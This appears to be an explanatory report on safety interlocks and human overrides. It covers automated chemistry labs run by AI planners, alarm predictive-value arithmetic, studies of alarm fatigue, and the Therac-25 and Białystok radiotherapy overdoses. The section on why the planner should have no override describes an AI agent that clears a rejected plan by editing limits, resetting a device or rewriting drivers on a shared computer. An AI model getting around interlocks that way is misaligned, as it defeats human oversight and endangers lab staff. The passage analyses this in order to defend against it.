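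The agent is not allowed to rewrite a driver, the low-level code that controls a device, during an experiment. Between experiments, a coding agent may propose changes, which enter the catalogue after someone has reviewed and validated them and restarted the driver's service. Engineers have only short pieces of code to review, because each command does one thing, such as dispensing a volume or moving to a position.

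Ren and colleagues do not claim that every command in the catalogue is safe. They rely on range checks, interlocks, laboratory procedures and human approval for chemical safety, and they leave a simulator to future work. They do not report how many dangerous commands were blocked or let through.

### Safe steps in an unsafe order

In an invented example, an agent has to dissolve a solid in warm acetone, using a glass reactor that can withstand twice atmospheric pressure. It sends commands to close the vent, pump in 50 millilitres of acetone, and heat to 90 °C. All three commands pass because the valve's driver accepts "open" or "closed", the pump's driver accepts up to 100 millilitres, and the heater's driver accepts up to 150 °C, which other experiments need.

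Acetone boils at 56 °C. In a sealed vessel at 90 °C, the vapour and trapped air would reach nearly four times atmospheric pressure, and the glass could burst beside a hot heater. A range check cannot detect this hazard because each value is within its own range. The heater's driver could block heating past the boiling point while the vent is closed, but a driver that handles only the heater has no reading from the valve and no record of the solvent.

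The orchestration software has both. Under CRUTD, the simulation would track the pressure through all three commands, and the kernel would reject the plan before the pump started. If the agent submitted the commands one at a time, the kernel would still catch the problem, but only at the heating step, because that simulation would begin with a closed vessel full of acetone. If the software had the wrong solvent on record, the last protection would be a pressure switch that cuts the heater's power, or a relief valve.

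*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, software built by Google researchers that keeps a running record of every container, lid, liquid level and pipette tip. Each block of commands must pass a simulation that starts from that record, and the software repeats the check against the live state just before it sends the commands. It can reject an instruction to pipette into a plate that an earlier step covered, or to draw from a well that an earlier step emptied. In one experiment, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together. The simulator rejected the command because the tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, and the agent switched to seven tips.

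The simulator also passed a protocol that failed on the bench. The agent had set the tips to the very bottom of the wells, where some pressed against the plastic and were partly blocked. Each step should have halved the concentration of dye, but for three of the four dyes it fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. The agent suspected poor mixing, and a human operator found the full cause by watching video of the wells. These tests used only dye and water, so such a mistake ruins a day's data, but with reactive chemicals a wrong volume could itself be hazardous. Delley and colleagues do not report what share of errors the simulator catches or how often it rejects a sound plan.

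### Human approval of hazardous steps

The value of human approval in a laboratory, like that of the pharmacist's review of a drug order, depends on what the approver can see. At one of the lower levels of automation in *Safe-SDL*, a person approves every step. In the acetone example, that person would receive three ordinary requests. Osprey, an existing system that Zhang and colleagues discuss, instead has a person approve the complete plan before any hardware moves, and shows how the steps depend on one another. A chemist who reads the whole plan might notice the closed vent.

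PUDA leaves approval to the laboratory. An agent can explain what it is about to do and wait for consent before it moves an instrument, applies a voltage, heats a reactor or uses up a sample. In VERID's supervised runs, the operator's approval applies only to the exact script that passed the simulation, which prevents an agent from revising a plan after someone has approved it.

The AutoLabs study gives some evidence of how well people check an agent's plans. An expert engineer working with the system improved its protocols considerably, but still overlooked missing stir-rate commands, caps assigned to the wrong plate, and an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment. Non-experts who answered the system's clarifying questions produced less accurate protocols than the system did alone. The study covered only five experiments on one robot, and it examined procedural errors rather than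 hazard recognition. Even so, the results suggest that approval from whoever is on duty may add little. The check is also not independent if the approver relies on the agent's own explanation of the plan.

### Chemist Eye and the cost of false alarms

Chemist Eye, developed at the University of Liverpool, detects safety problems using cameras linked to a vision-language model, a learned model that answers written questions about images. In *Chemist Eye*, Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) installed the system in a laboratory with three mobile robots. The model checks for people who are not wearing lab coats or may have collapsed. Separate infrared cameras monitor chosen spots and report a possible fire if the temperature passes a threshold, which the researchers set at 55 °C for the tests. If a coat is missing, the system freezes the robots, plays a spoken warning and messages staff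 after ten minutes. If somebody seems to have collapsed or a fire may have started, it alerts staff at once and uses the model to choose where to send the robots.

The main results are 88% for spotting hazards and 95% for decisions. Both come from recordings replayed in simulation, because the university's safety rules prohibited real fires and staged emergencies near moving robots.

The 88% concerns recognition. With one worker in view and the best wording of the questions, the better model classified 97.5% of images correctly for lab coats and 97% for posture. The wording mattered a great deal, since the same model managed only 74% on coats when asked a plain yes-or-no question. The researchers then tried 900 harder images with up to three people, some partly hidden. An earlier version of the paper, Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2025), had no such test and gave the overall figure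 as 97%. The results for collapsed workers on the harder images show how two language-based models compare with YOLOv8-pose, a conventional program that locates the joints of the body:

| Detector | Missed a person who was down | Raised an alarm when nobody was down | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 1.7% | 25% | 18 seconds |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 2.9% | 17% | 12 seconds |
| YOLOv8-pose | 36.7% | 2.3% | 0.009 seconds |

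Even with a miss rate of only 2% or 3%, the system could repeatedly miss the same person, because a bench that hides somebody in one image will probably hide them in the next. False alarms would be the bigger problem from day to day. The system treats kneeling, crouching and bending as possible accidents, so a chemist reaching into a low cupboard could trigger an alert even when the model describes the scene correctly. A monitor that wrongly flags one image in six would send many alerts a day. Because real collapses are rare, nearly all the alerts would be false, and colleagues would soon stop running to look.

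The lab-coat check has more direct consequences. On the harder images, the two language-based models were wrong about 14% and 17% of the time. If the model overlooks a missing coat, the robots keep moving near an unprotected person. It can also fail to see a coat that is there, which stops the robots and the experiments. These false stops would give staff a strong motive to switch the monitor off.

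The 95% figure measures where the robots went, and it comes from sets of ten trials. A trial failed if the model sent a robot too close to the danger, made robots block each other or named a position that did not exist. The high scores came when the software had already removed the unsafe positions from the list. Without that filter, the models succeeded in one to six of ten fire trials. In the collapsed-worker trials with the filter, LLaVA-7B succeeded 19 times out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 75%, while LLaVA-Phi3 succeeded only 8 times out of 20. Much of the success therefore came from an ordinary rule about safe distances. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues concede that a solvent fire can spread within seconds, probably before the robots could get clear. On this evidence, Chemist Eye could be a useful extra alarm, but a laboratory should not rely on it as an interlock.

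### Why the planner should have no override

Hospital staff can override many interlocks because they may know something that the machine does not. There is a strong case for denying an AI planner an override, even though it may also be right when the interlock is wrong. Nobody can yet prove that a large planning model will behave safely. According to Zhang and colleagues, methods for verifying neural networks work on restricted designs and do not extend to models of this size. *From Sensing to Reasoning* reports that none of the models it covers, including GPT, Llama and LLaVA models, exceeded 80% overall accuracy on laboratory tasks with protocol and safety constraints. Newer models may well do better, but even a planner that gets one command in 10,000 wrong would make an error about once a week in a laboratory that runs 1,500 commands a day.

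A planner also responds to a rejection by trying again. Safe-SDL and PUDA both return the reason for a failure so that the agent can revise its plan, which is how the catalyst example ends well. But an agent that can also edit the limit or reset the device could clear the error that way instead, even without any harmful intent. The agent should therefore have no command that disables the interlock and no access to the computer that stores the limits. For the worst hazards, the cut-out should be wired directly to the power supply.

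By that standard PUDA's rule is incomplete. Ren and colleagues describe the ban on rewriting drivers during a run as "temporal and procedural", and they suggest that a coding agent can install the software and start the drivers' services. In the simplest set-up the agent and the drivers share one computer, so the agent could change a driver despite the rule. Their agents can also reset a device after an error if the catalogue includes a reset command, so a laboratory should leave out any reset that clears a safety stop. VERID's separation is firmer, since its agents work remotely through a fixed set of tools and can run other code only in a confined workspace. *Safe-SDL* proposes a stronger separation, with the barrier filter on dedicated hardware, backed by rupture disks and relief valves that work without software.

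One objection to fixed limits is that they keep a laboratory within conditions that somebody has already studied, while research often aims to go beyond them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that limits could widen as the system gathers experience, but a planner that chooses the experiments would then have some influence over its own limits. Stopping can also be dangerous if it cuts off stirring or cooling in the middle of a reaction. The layers may also share a measurement, as a closed-loop controller and its alarm can. Zhang and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that could not tell a by-product from its target because the two had the same mass, and it carried on with the wrong material. Any later check that relied on the record would have repeated the mistake. These problems are reasons to let a qualified person intervene, but not good reasons to let the planner do so.

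### What the designs leave open about human overrides

*Safe-SDL* comes closest to specifying who may override an interlock. It makes scientists responsible for the aims of the research, safety engineers and compliance officers for the limits, and equipment suppliers and integrators for enforcement at the hardware. A scientist whose plan the kernel rejects would presumably have to ask a safety engineer to change the limit. The paper mentions operators' "override authority" only as a subject for future research, and suggests there that the kernel should explain its rejections so that people can recognise the false ones. In PUDA, a person who wants a command outside the permitted range can have the driver changed, but that also changes the range for every later experiment. PUDA records a username with each command, but agents would need their own accounts for anyone reading the log to tell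 their actions from a person's.

None of these designs sets a time limit on overrides. If an engineer raises a temperature limit for one reaction and forgets to lower it, the next reaction runs with the weaker protection and nothing in the log looks unusual. CRUTD could be adapted to prevent this by attaching each override to a single request, so that the override expires when the system releases the equipment.

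*Safe-SDL* proposes that the system drop to a lower level of automation after a safety incident and move up again only once staff have found the cause and verified the fix. It suggests requiring a record of typically hundreds of operations without an incident before promotion to a level with less supervision. That is modest evidence for a serious hazard, since 300 clean operations are still compatible with an incident rate of 1%. The rule for restoring automation also does not cover an interlock that a person has overridden. Before automatic work resumes, somebody would have to restore the limit and check that the software's record matches the bench, including any bottle or valve that a person moved by hand. The FDA addresses the same problem in closed-loop devices by advising users to enter manual treatment before the device resumes.

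In some processes a person cannot intervene once the run has begun, so any human override must be decided in advance. Flash Joule heating, for example, which makes new materials with a burst of electric current, can exceed 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds.

These papers contain no field data on human overrides. Zhang and colleagues list incidents from self-driving laboratories, including overheated reactions and robot collisions, but do not say whether anybody had overridden a check beforehand. Neither PUDA nor VERID comes with a record of people overruling its checks. The Chemist Eye tests replayed recordings, so nobody was working in the laboratory who might have had a reason to silence the system.

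## When an operator will override, and when that is a mistake

A nurse who sees a soft-limit warning on a pump has to judge whether the hazard is real. The natural starting point is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that signal a real hazard. It depends on how well the alarm detects hazards, how often it fires on safe actions and how common hazards are. Designers can adjust the first two, but they have little influence over the third, which often matters most.

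### How often an alarm is right

Let π be the share of entries that are hazardous. Let *s* be the alarm's sensitivity, the share of hazardous entries that set it off, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of safe entries that set it off. Real alarms then make up *s*π of all entries and false alarms make up *f*(1 − π), so

positive predictive value = *s*π / (*s*π + *f*(1 − π))

In a hypothetical example, 1 pump entry in 1,000 is hazardous, and the pump gives a warning for 95% of hazardous entries and 10% of safe ones. Among 100,000 entries, 95 of the 100 hazardous ones and 9,990 of the 99,900 safe ones trigger a warning. Only about 0.9% of the 10,085 warnings are for hazardous entries.

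If the designers cut false alarms to 1% of safe entries, the pump would give 999 false warnings and the predictive value would rise from 0.94% to about 8.7%. If they left the false alarm rate unchanged, even a pump that caught every hazard would have a predictive value of only 0.99%. For half the warnings to be real, the pump could warn on no more than about one safe entry in 1,000.

Moving the original pump to a ward where 1 entry in 100 is hazardous would also raise the predictive value, to about 8.8%, without changing the software. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used this effect in laboratory experiments. Throughout, their alarm caught 80% of faults and fired on 40% of sound products. They produced predictive values from 10% to 90% by changing only how common the faults were.

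The same effect makes some experiments a poor guide to hospitals. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, half of the products participants inspected were faulty, and the better of two alarm systems was right 90% of the time. If only one product in 1,000 had been faulty, fewer than 1% of that system's alarms would have been correct.

The same arithmetic applies to alarms that use machine learning. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions*, a 2026 feasibility study, used public recordings from wearable sensors to test a learned model that detects people getting out of bed. Raising the alarm threshold from 0.20 to 0.70 cut false alarms from 4.0 to 0.7 an hour, but sensitivity fell from 94% to 87%.

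A strict threshold can prevent a system from ever warning about a particular symptom. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated a learned warning system for nine symptoms. At one setting, 28.5% of its nausea alarms were right, three times the underlying rate of nausea, though it caught only about a third of cases. The researchers then applied a single risk threshold to all nine symptoms so that alarms would precede no more than 10% of treatments. Under that threshold, the system gave no nausea alarms.

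### When stopping is worth its cost

A low predictive value does not by itself justify an override, because the harm may be severe. An operator should stop if

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the hazard is real, *H* is the harm that stopping would avoid, and *C* is the cost of stopping, including any delay to the patient. The probability should take in everything the operator knows, such as the patient's condition. An operator who knows nothing beyond the alarm has to use its predictive value. At 0.94%, stopping is worthwhile only if the harm is more than 106 times the cost. At 8.7%, the harm need only be about 12 times the cost.

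Suppose the time and trouble of stopping to correct an entry equal 1 unit of harm. If an overdose of one drug would do 50 units of harm, the expected harm from proceeding is about 0.5, and the nurse should override. If an overdose of an opioid would do 1,000 units, the expected harm is 9.4, and the nurse should stop. The pump may show the same message in both cases.

Often the operator can also check, for example by comparing the syringe label with the order. If a check carries a loss of *k* and always gives the right answer, the average loss from checking is *k* + *pC*, since the operator still has to stop when the hazard is real. Suppose the loss is 20 units for abandoning an infusion, 1,000 for the hazard, and 1 for a check. The average loss is then 9.4 for proceeding, 20 for stopping, and about 1.2 for checking. A nurse with no way to check would therefore be right to override, but it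 would be a mistake to override without checking when a check was possible.

The answer also depends on whose burdens the rule includes. The nurse bears the delay and the phone calls immediately, while the patient bears most of the harm from an overdose. A nurse under pressure may therefore override at a probability of overdose at which the hospital, or the patient, would want a stop.

### How overrides can be right and still defeat the alarm

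Suppose staff cannot tell the pump's real warnings from its false ones, and they override 96% of the 10,085 warnings. About 9,590 of these overrides are harmless, and about 91 let a real hazard through. More than 99% of the overrides are therefore correct, but the warnings stop only about 4 of the 95 hazards they detect.

Now suppose that staff can usually tell the difference, and override 99% of false warnings but only 10% of real ones. Their override rate is higher, but far fewer hazards get through:

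| Staff | Override rate | Overrides that were harmless | Real hazards let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell real warnings from false | 96% | 99.1% | 91 of 95 |
| Usually can | 98% | 99.9% | About 10 of 95 |

An override rate alone therefore cannot show whether an interlock is working. Reviewing whether overrides were appropriate can also mislead. If reviewers drew 100 overrides at random from the first group, there would be about a 39% chance that all were harmless. To find the problem, they would have to start from the real hazards and count how many were overridden.

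A harmless outcome also does not prove that an override was right. Under the rule, a nurse should stop at every opioid warning, even though more than 99 in 100 stops would turn out to be unnecessary. A nurse who overrides will nearly always see nothing go wrong, so the mistake is hard to learn from.

### How people respond to repeated false alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz gave the best-known account of this learning in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He argued that false alarms make warnings less credible, so people respond to later ones more slowly or not at all. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a brief by the UCL Warning Research Centre, likewise reports that people act less over time on warnings of hazards with many false alarms. If the same is true of interlocks, staff will override more often as they gain experience of an alarm that is often false.

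*Reconsidering The "Conventional Wisdom"* surveyed people about weather emergencies and questioned the assumption that false alarms make people think a danger is less severe. But it measured beliefs about the danger, not trust in the warnings, and a nurse who is convinced that opioid overdoses kill can still think the pump's warnings are worthless.

Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, tried to measure the effect by having 138 students respond to alarms while working on other tasks. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate the alarms were true, a pattern called probability matching. About 10% responded to all the alarms or to none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the other task also modestly affected responses.

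Matching is a poor strategy if the only aim is to maximize correct decisions. When 25% of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random quarter of them is correct 62.5% of the time. Someone who ignores them all is correct 75% of the time but catches no hazards. With the hypothetical pump, a nurse who matched would respond to about 1% of warnings and miss about 94 of the 95 real hazards.

Manzey and colleagues found more variation between individuals. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant and could not check whether an alarm was true. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, the students responded to nearly all of them. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some, and 3 responded to nearly all. The average response rates resembled probability matching, in which people respond to alarms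 about as often as the alarms are true, but few individuals behaved that way. A ward's average override rate could likewise hide a group of staff who dismiss almost every alarm.

The students could earn the same reward for avoiding a miss as for avoiding a false alarm, so those whose alarms were mostly false did best by ignoring them. Manzey and colleagues call this a rational choice, "albeit not with respect to safety".

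In the second experiment, the researchers let 80 students check each alarm, which took about eight seconds away from another task. Even when 90% of alarms were false, the students checked most of them, and none ignored nearly all. When 90% were true, many students acted without checking. They accepted a 10% risk of a needless action but not a 10% risk of a miss, although both carried the same penalty. Because of this caution, students in the groups with mostly unreliable alarms completed about a fifth less of their other work than in the first experiment.

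In a third experiment, making the check take nearly twice as long changed little. In a fourth, 60 students had an extra task instead of a longer check, and those whose alarms were 90% false went back to ignoring most of them. This suggests that a quick check may be of little use on a ward if nobody has time to make it. However, the participants were students in short sessions, and even their worst alarm had a predictive value about ten times that of the invented pump.

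### When the machine gives no warning

Operators also have to decide how to respond when no alarm sounds. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no action when it does not. A pilot with a carburettor ice warning light complies by dealing with the ice when the light comes on, and relies on the light by not looking for ice when it is off.

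Meyer argues that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and missed hazards mainly reduce reliance. False alarms should therefore increase overrides without making staff more watchful when the machine is silent. In the pump example, 5 of the 89,915 entries that raise no alarm are missed hazards, or about one in 18,000. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% lowers that only to about one in 20,000, so staff gain almost no new reason to rely on silence, although they may still become more trusting.

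The experiments by Manzey and colleagues mostly support this separation. Students who had no means of checking relied on a dependable green light however many false alarms the system gave. Students who could check were sensitive to misses. They checked almost no green lights when 98% were correct, but about 40% when 93% were correct. But Manzey and colleagues acknowledge other studies in which false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, as one might expect if people judge the device as a whole.

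In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three ways that people and automation go wrong together. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as when an operator lets a controller act on a faulty reading. Disuse is neglecting automation, as when an operator routinely overrides a sound interlock. Abuse is automating a task without proper regard for how this will affect the people who work with it. The two authors say that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that these often occur because designers choose a threshold without considering how rare the hazard is. On that view, a high override rate is first a reason to examine the alarm.

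*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation bias and on complacency, the inadequate monitoring of an automated system. Researchers had usually studied the two separately, but the paper explains both through attention. People become complacent when they have several tasks and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. The theory predicts that a busy operator will fail to overrule a machine that is wrong. An operator who hurriedly presses a key to bypass a correct warning may do so for a similar reason, since this also saves the time needed to look at the evidence.

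### Taking over from a controller

Closed-loop controllers raise a different difficulty, because an operator who overrides one usually has to control the process by hand. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, analysed this problem in chemical plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. Taking over demands more skill than normal operation, but the operator has had less practice than someone who controls the process every day. A formerly expert operator may overcorrect, and then be unable to tell whether the process or the correction is at fault.

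The operator may also not know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an anaesthetist who suddenly has to take over from an automatic drug controller may have only seconds to do the same for the patient.

Watching the controller more closely only partly solves the problem. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. If the computer was installed because it decides better and faster than a person, the operator also cannot check each decision in time. At most, they can judge whether the results look acceptable.

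This theory predicts that people will override controllers late and sometimes badly, and that the problem will get worse as failures become rarer. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response where a failure develops within seconds. In other cases, operators need regular practice at the controls or on a simulator. Operators of the most successful automation may need the most training, because they so rarely take over.

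### Where the predictions conflict

The theories predict different effects from a better alarm. Suppose designers raise the invented pump's predictive value from 0.9% to 8.7%. If staff match their responses to the alarm's reliability, the override rate will fall only from about 99% to 91%. If they follow the decision rule and the harm is 50 times as bad as stopping, they should stop whenever a warning has more than a 2% chance of being correct, so they would go from overriding every warning to overriding none. Manzey and colleagues found both mixed and all-or-none responses among people using the same alarm, so the override rate on a real ward would probably fall between these predictions.

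Researchers also disagree about the effect of workload. Parasuraman and Manzey associate a heavy load with complacency, which implies fewer interventions. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 paper in which operators left most decisions to the computer when they had little to do, and overrode it much more often when they were busy. The fourth experiment by Manzey and colleagues may explain both findings. Under a heavier load, students checked less and relied on the alarm's record, accepting alarms that were usually right and ignoring those that were usually wrong. By that reasoning, a busy nurse will dismiss warnings from a pump that often gives false ones and trust an insulin controller that has worked well for months, and may be wrong in either case.

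Another tension is over how often people should have to intervene. Breznitz's theory and Parasuraman and Riley's both support reducing false alarms, while Bainbridge points out that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in thinking about and controlling the process. False alarms are poor practice, however, because people mostly learn to press a key. A hospital could remove them and provide the practice separately.

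### Whether alarm fatigue is a fault in the operator

The term "alarm fatigue" is open to a serious objection because it suggests a weakness in the person. If fewer than 1% of warnings are real, the decision rule may recommend overriding them. In that case the nurse has correctly learned that most of the warnings are false, and retraining the nurse would address the wrong problem. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a 2025 review, also found no agreed definition of the term, although researchers generally treat the condition as a form of desensitisation.

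Some clinical experience appears to support the objection. According to *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value*, many intensive care units silence or disable the sounds on their bedside monitors, and this has reduced noise without obviously making the monitoring worse. But if real hazards are rare, a unit could miss most of those its alarms detect for a long time before anyone noticed a pattern.

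Staff who respond reasonably to warnings would vary their response with the circumstances. They would override a warning about a low-risk drug but stop for the same warning about an opioid. They would check more often when checking was easy, and take the alarm more seriously after its designers had improved it. Someone who has become desensitised presses the override key every time. A habit that began as a sensible response to a bad alarm can persist after the alarm improves, or carry over to a more dangerous drug.

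Both descriptions can therefore fit the same ward, and researchers cannot use a log of key presses to tell them apart. *From perception to response*, a 2026 review of wearable monitors for hospital patients, recommends that studies report whether staff acknowledged an alert, went to the bedside and changed the treatment. With such records, researchers could at least see whether staff checked before they dismissed an alarm.

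Even a reasonable override can leave the patient unprotected. When staff cannot check an alarm and missing a real hazard would be disastrous, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring them to respond every time, just as airline pilots must follow collision-avoidance instructions to climb or descend. With the invented pump, this rule would mean about 106 stops for each real hazard. Few wards could sustain that, so the hospital would have to reduce false alarms before it could reasonably require staff to respond to every remaining one.

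## Investigations of accidents with radiotherapy machines and laboratory lasers

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave its operators frequent alarms that were nearly always harmless, much like the least reliable alarms in the laboratory experiments. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of these machines, which are known to have given six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files. The Therac-25 ran on conventional software, and none of the other machines described here used machine learning either.

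### Software in place of hardware

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. For electrons, magnets spread a narrow beam until it was weak enough to be safe. For X-rays, the beam struck a target, and the resulting X-rays passed through a cone-shaped filter that absorbed much of the radiation, so the machine needed a beam current about 100 times greater. A turntable rotated the right equipment into place for each mode. If the X-ray current came on with the filter out of position, the patient could receive a very large dose.

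The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had helped to build an earlier model, the Therac-20, which had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the beam. For the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this work and left out some of the hardware protection. A single programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing some code from earlier models.

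AECL analysed the new machine's safety in March 1983 with a fault tree, a diagram of how separate failures could combine to cause an accident. It assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and left out any that remained. The only computer faults it considered were broken components and random errors from causes such as electrical noise. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either figure. This kind of analysis could not have predicted the accidents in Tyler, Texas, where no component broke.

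### Pauses, suspensions and the proceed key

*The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's paper, describes two ways the Therac-25 could stop when it detected a fault. After a treatment suspension, the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a treatment pause, the operator could override the stop by pressing "P", for "proceed", and carry on with the same settings. The machine allowed this up to five times before it suspended treatment.

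Some error messages were only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not explain the numbers, and an FDA memorandum noted that nothing in the supplied materials suggested that these malfunctions could endanger a patient. One operator testified that stops were common and that she had become insensitive to them. She had heard during training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, which staff attributed to underdoses. Investigating 40 stops for ten minutes each would have taken more than six hours.

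In July 1985, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, was having radiotherapy for cervical cancer when the machine paused after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P to resume treatment four times, and each time the machine paused again and still showed no dose. After the fifth pause, the machine suspended treatment. A hospital technician found nothing wrong with it. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received an absorbed radiation dose of 130 to 170 grays, compared with about 2 grays in a usual single treatment. She died of her cancer that November, but the overdose had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a hip replacement had she lived.

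The Canadian regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment, which would have removed the option to press P. AECL instead reduced the number of retries from five to three. The regulator and a consultant to the Hamilton clinic also recommended an independent device to verify the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one then.

AECL blamed the accident on a small switch that sensed the turntable's position, although it could not reproduce the failure. It modified the switches and told hospitals that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Leveson and Turner think a software error was the more likely cause.

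In Yakima, Washington, a patient developed striped burns on her hip after treatment in December 1985. The hospital's physicist later wrote that staff had not believed she had received an overdose because of the modifications and the claimed improvement. They looked for other explanations, and X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL told them that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

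### The two accidents in Tyler

On 21 March 1986, a man came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for his ninth treatment, 1.8 grays of electrons to the upper back. The operator was experienced and typed quickly. She entered "x" for X-rays out of habit, since most patients received them, then moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electrons. The other entries were correct, so she pressed the return key repeatedly to keep them. The screen displayed "verified" and "beam ready", and she switched on the beam.

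Her correction had triggered a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which programs running at the same time use shared data. It worked as follows:

1. When the operator first entered the mode, a set-up routine looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. The routine needed to watch for edits throughout this time, but a programming error made it stop checking after the first of several short delays.
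3. The operator changed the mode within the eight seconds. The new mode appeared on her screen, but the set-up routine did not act on it.
4. A separate routine read the new mode and moved the turntable to the position for electrons.

The beam was now set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, and the software apparently had no check that compared the two. The fault occurred only when someone edited the settings quickly, so operators became more likely to trigger it as they gained practice.

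The machine soon stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause. A sheet on its side described this as a "dose input 2" error, which an AECL technician later said meant a dose that was either too high or too low. The display showed 6 monitor units, the machine's measure of dose, out of the 202 the operator had requested. She responded as usual by pressing P.

The patient had felt something like an electric shock or hot coffee on his back and was getting up to find help when the second exposure hit him. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She learned something was wrong when he pounded on the treatment-room door. Later simulations suggested a dose of 165 to 250 grays to a spot about a centimetre across. He became paralysed in both legs and one arm, and died five months later.

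Pressing P was reasonable given the information the operator had, because the screen showed an underdose and the machine classed the fault as minor. The harm came from a design that treated an overdose as a pause and gave the operator a false reading to judge it by. If the monitors had worked, she could have checked on the patient with almost no effort or delay.

Engineers from AECL tested the machine for a day without reproducing the message, and one reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. They suggested an electrical fault, which an independent firm then ruled out. The clinic resumed treatment on 7 April.

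Four days later, the same operator made the same correction while preparing a man with skin cancer on his face. Malfunction 54 appeared again. This time the intercom was working, and she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning for help. She went straight to him without pressing P, but he died three weeks later from the single exposure.

The second death shows that a stricter rule on restarting could have done little. If every pause had been a suspension, the first Tyler patient would have escaped the second exposure, and the Hamilton patient might have received less radiation. But the software stopped the beam only after it had delivered a massive dose. The machine needed an interlock that checked the turntable against the beam settings before the beam came on to prevent the first exposure.

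The Tyler hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out the cause with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After some practice, he could edit quickly enough to produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL could not reproduce it until he explained that the edits had to be made quickly.

### The same fault on the Therac-20

The Therac-20 contained the same programming error as the Therac-25 but injured nobody. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers whenever a new class of students began to use it. This might happen three times a week and then not again for months. After the Tyler accidents, Borger found that certain unusual editing sequences caused the shutdowns, and he traced them to the shared error.

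On the Therac-20, circuits independent of the software kept the beam from turning on when the software made an error. Operators could not bypass this protection with a key press. Leveson and Turner describe the error there as "just a nuisance". The protection also hid the error. Shutdowns had been occurring since the centre acquired the machine, but because they harmed no one, their cause remained unknown until patients had died elsewhere. A hospital that only resets an interlock after it acts can miss signs of a fault in the equipment.

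### An interlock that failed unnoticed in Białystok

On 27 February 2001, a power cut shut down a radiotherapy machine in Białystok, Poland, during a treatment. Staff checked the controls, restarted the machine and treated that patient and four others. All five suffered radiation injuries that required surgery. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated at the Polish government's request.

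According to the IAEA's *Accidental Overexposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Białystok* (2004), two faults combined to cause the overexposure. A fuse in the dose monitors' power supply had failed, so the display gave a low reading while the machine drove the current in its electron gun to the maximum. An interlock should have prevented treatment in this condition, but one of its diodes had already broken, and no one had noticed.

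The staff then made an adjustment that increased the harm. Holmberg (2007), in *Accident prevention in radiotherapy*, writes that tests after the restart showed a low dose rate, and that staff raised the limit on the gun's filament current so they could finish the remaining treatments. The IAEA's *Accident prevention in case of radiotherapy equipment malfunction* also attributes the change to staff, although the executive summary of the agency's full investigation mentions the high setting but not who made the change. At that setting, the machine could deliver about 100 grays a minute.

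The interlock in Białystok had stopped working without the staff knowing. Nobody had overridden or defeated it, but staff did remove a second protection by raising the current limit. The IAEA says that, as far as practicable, only engineers with the manufacturer's training should be able to adjust this limit.

As in Tyler, staff in Białystok responded to a low dose reading by delivering more radiation. A low reading can mean that the patient is getting too little radiation or that the monitor has stopped measuring properly, and these call for opposite responses. The IAEA therefore recommends measuring the beam's output after a power failure or an odd reading, before treating anyone. The Białystok staff measured it only after two patients had felt itching or burning.

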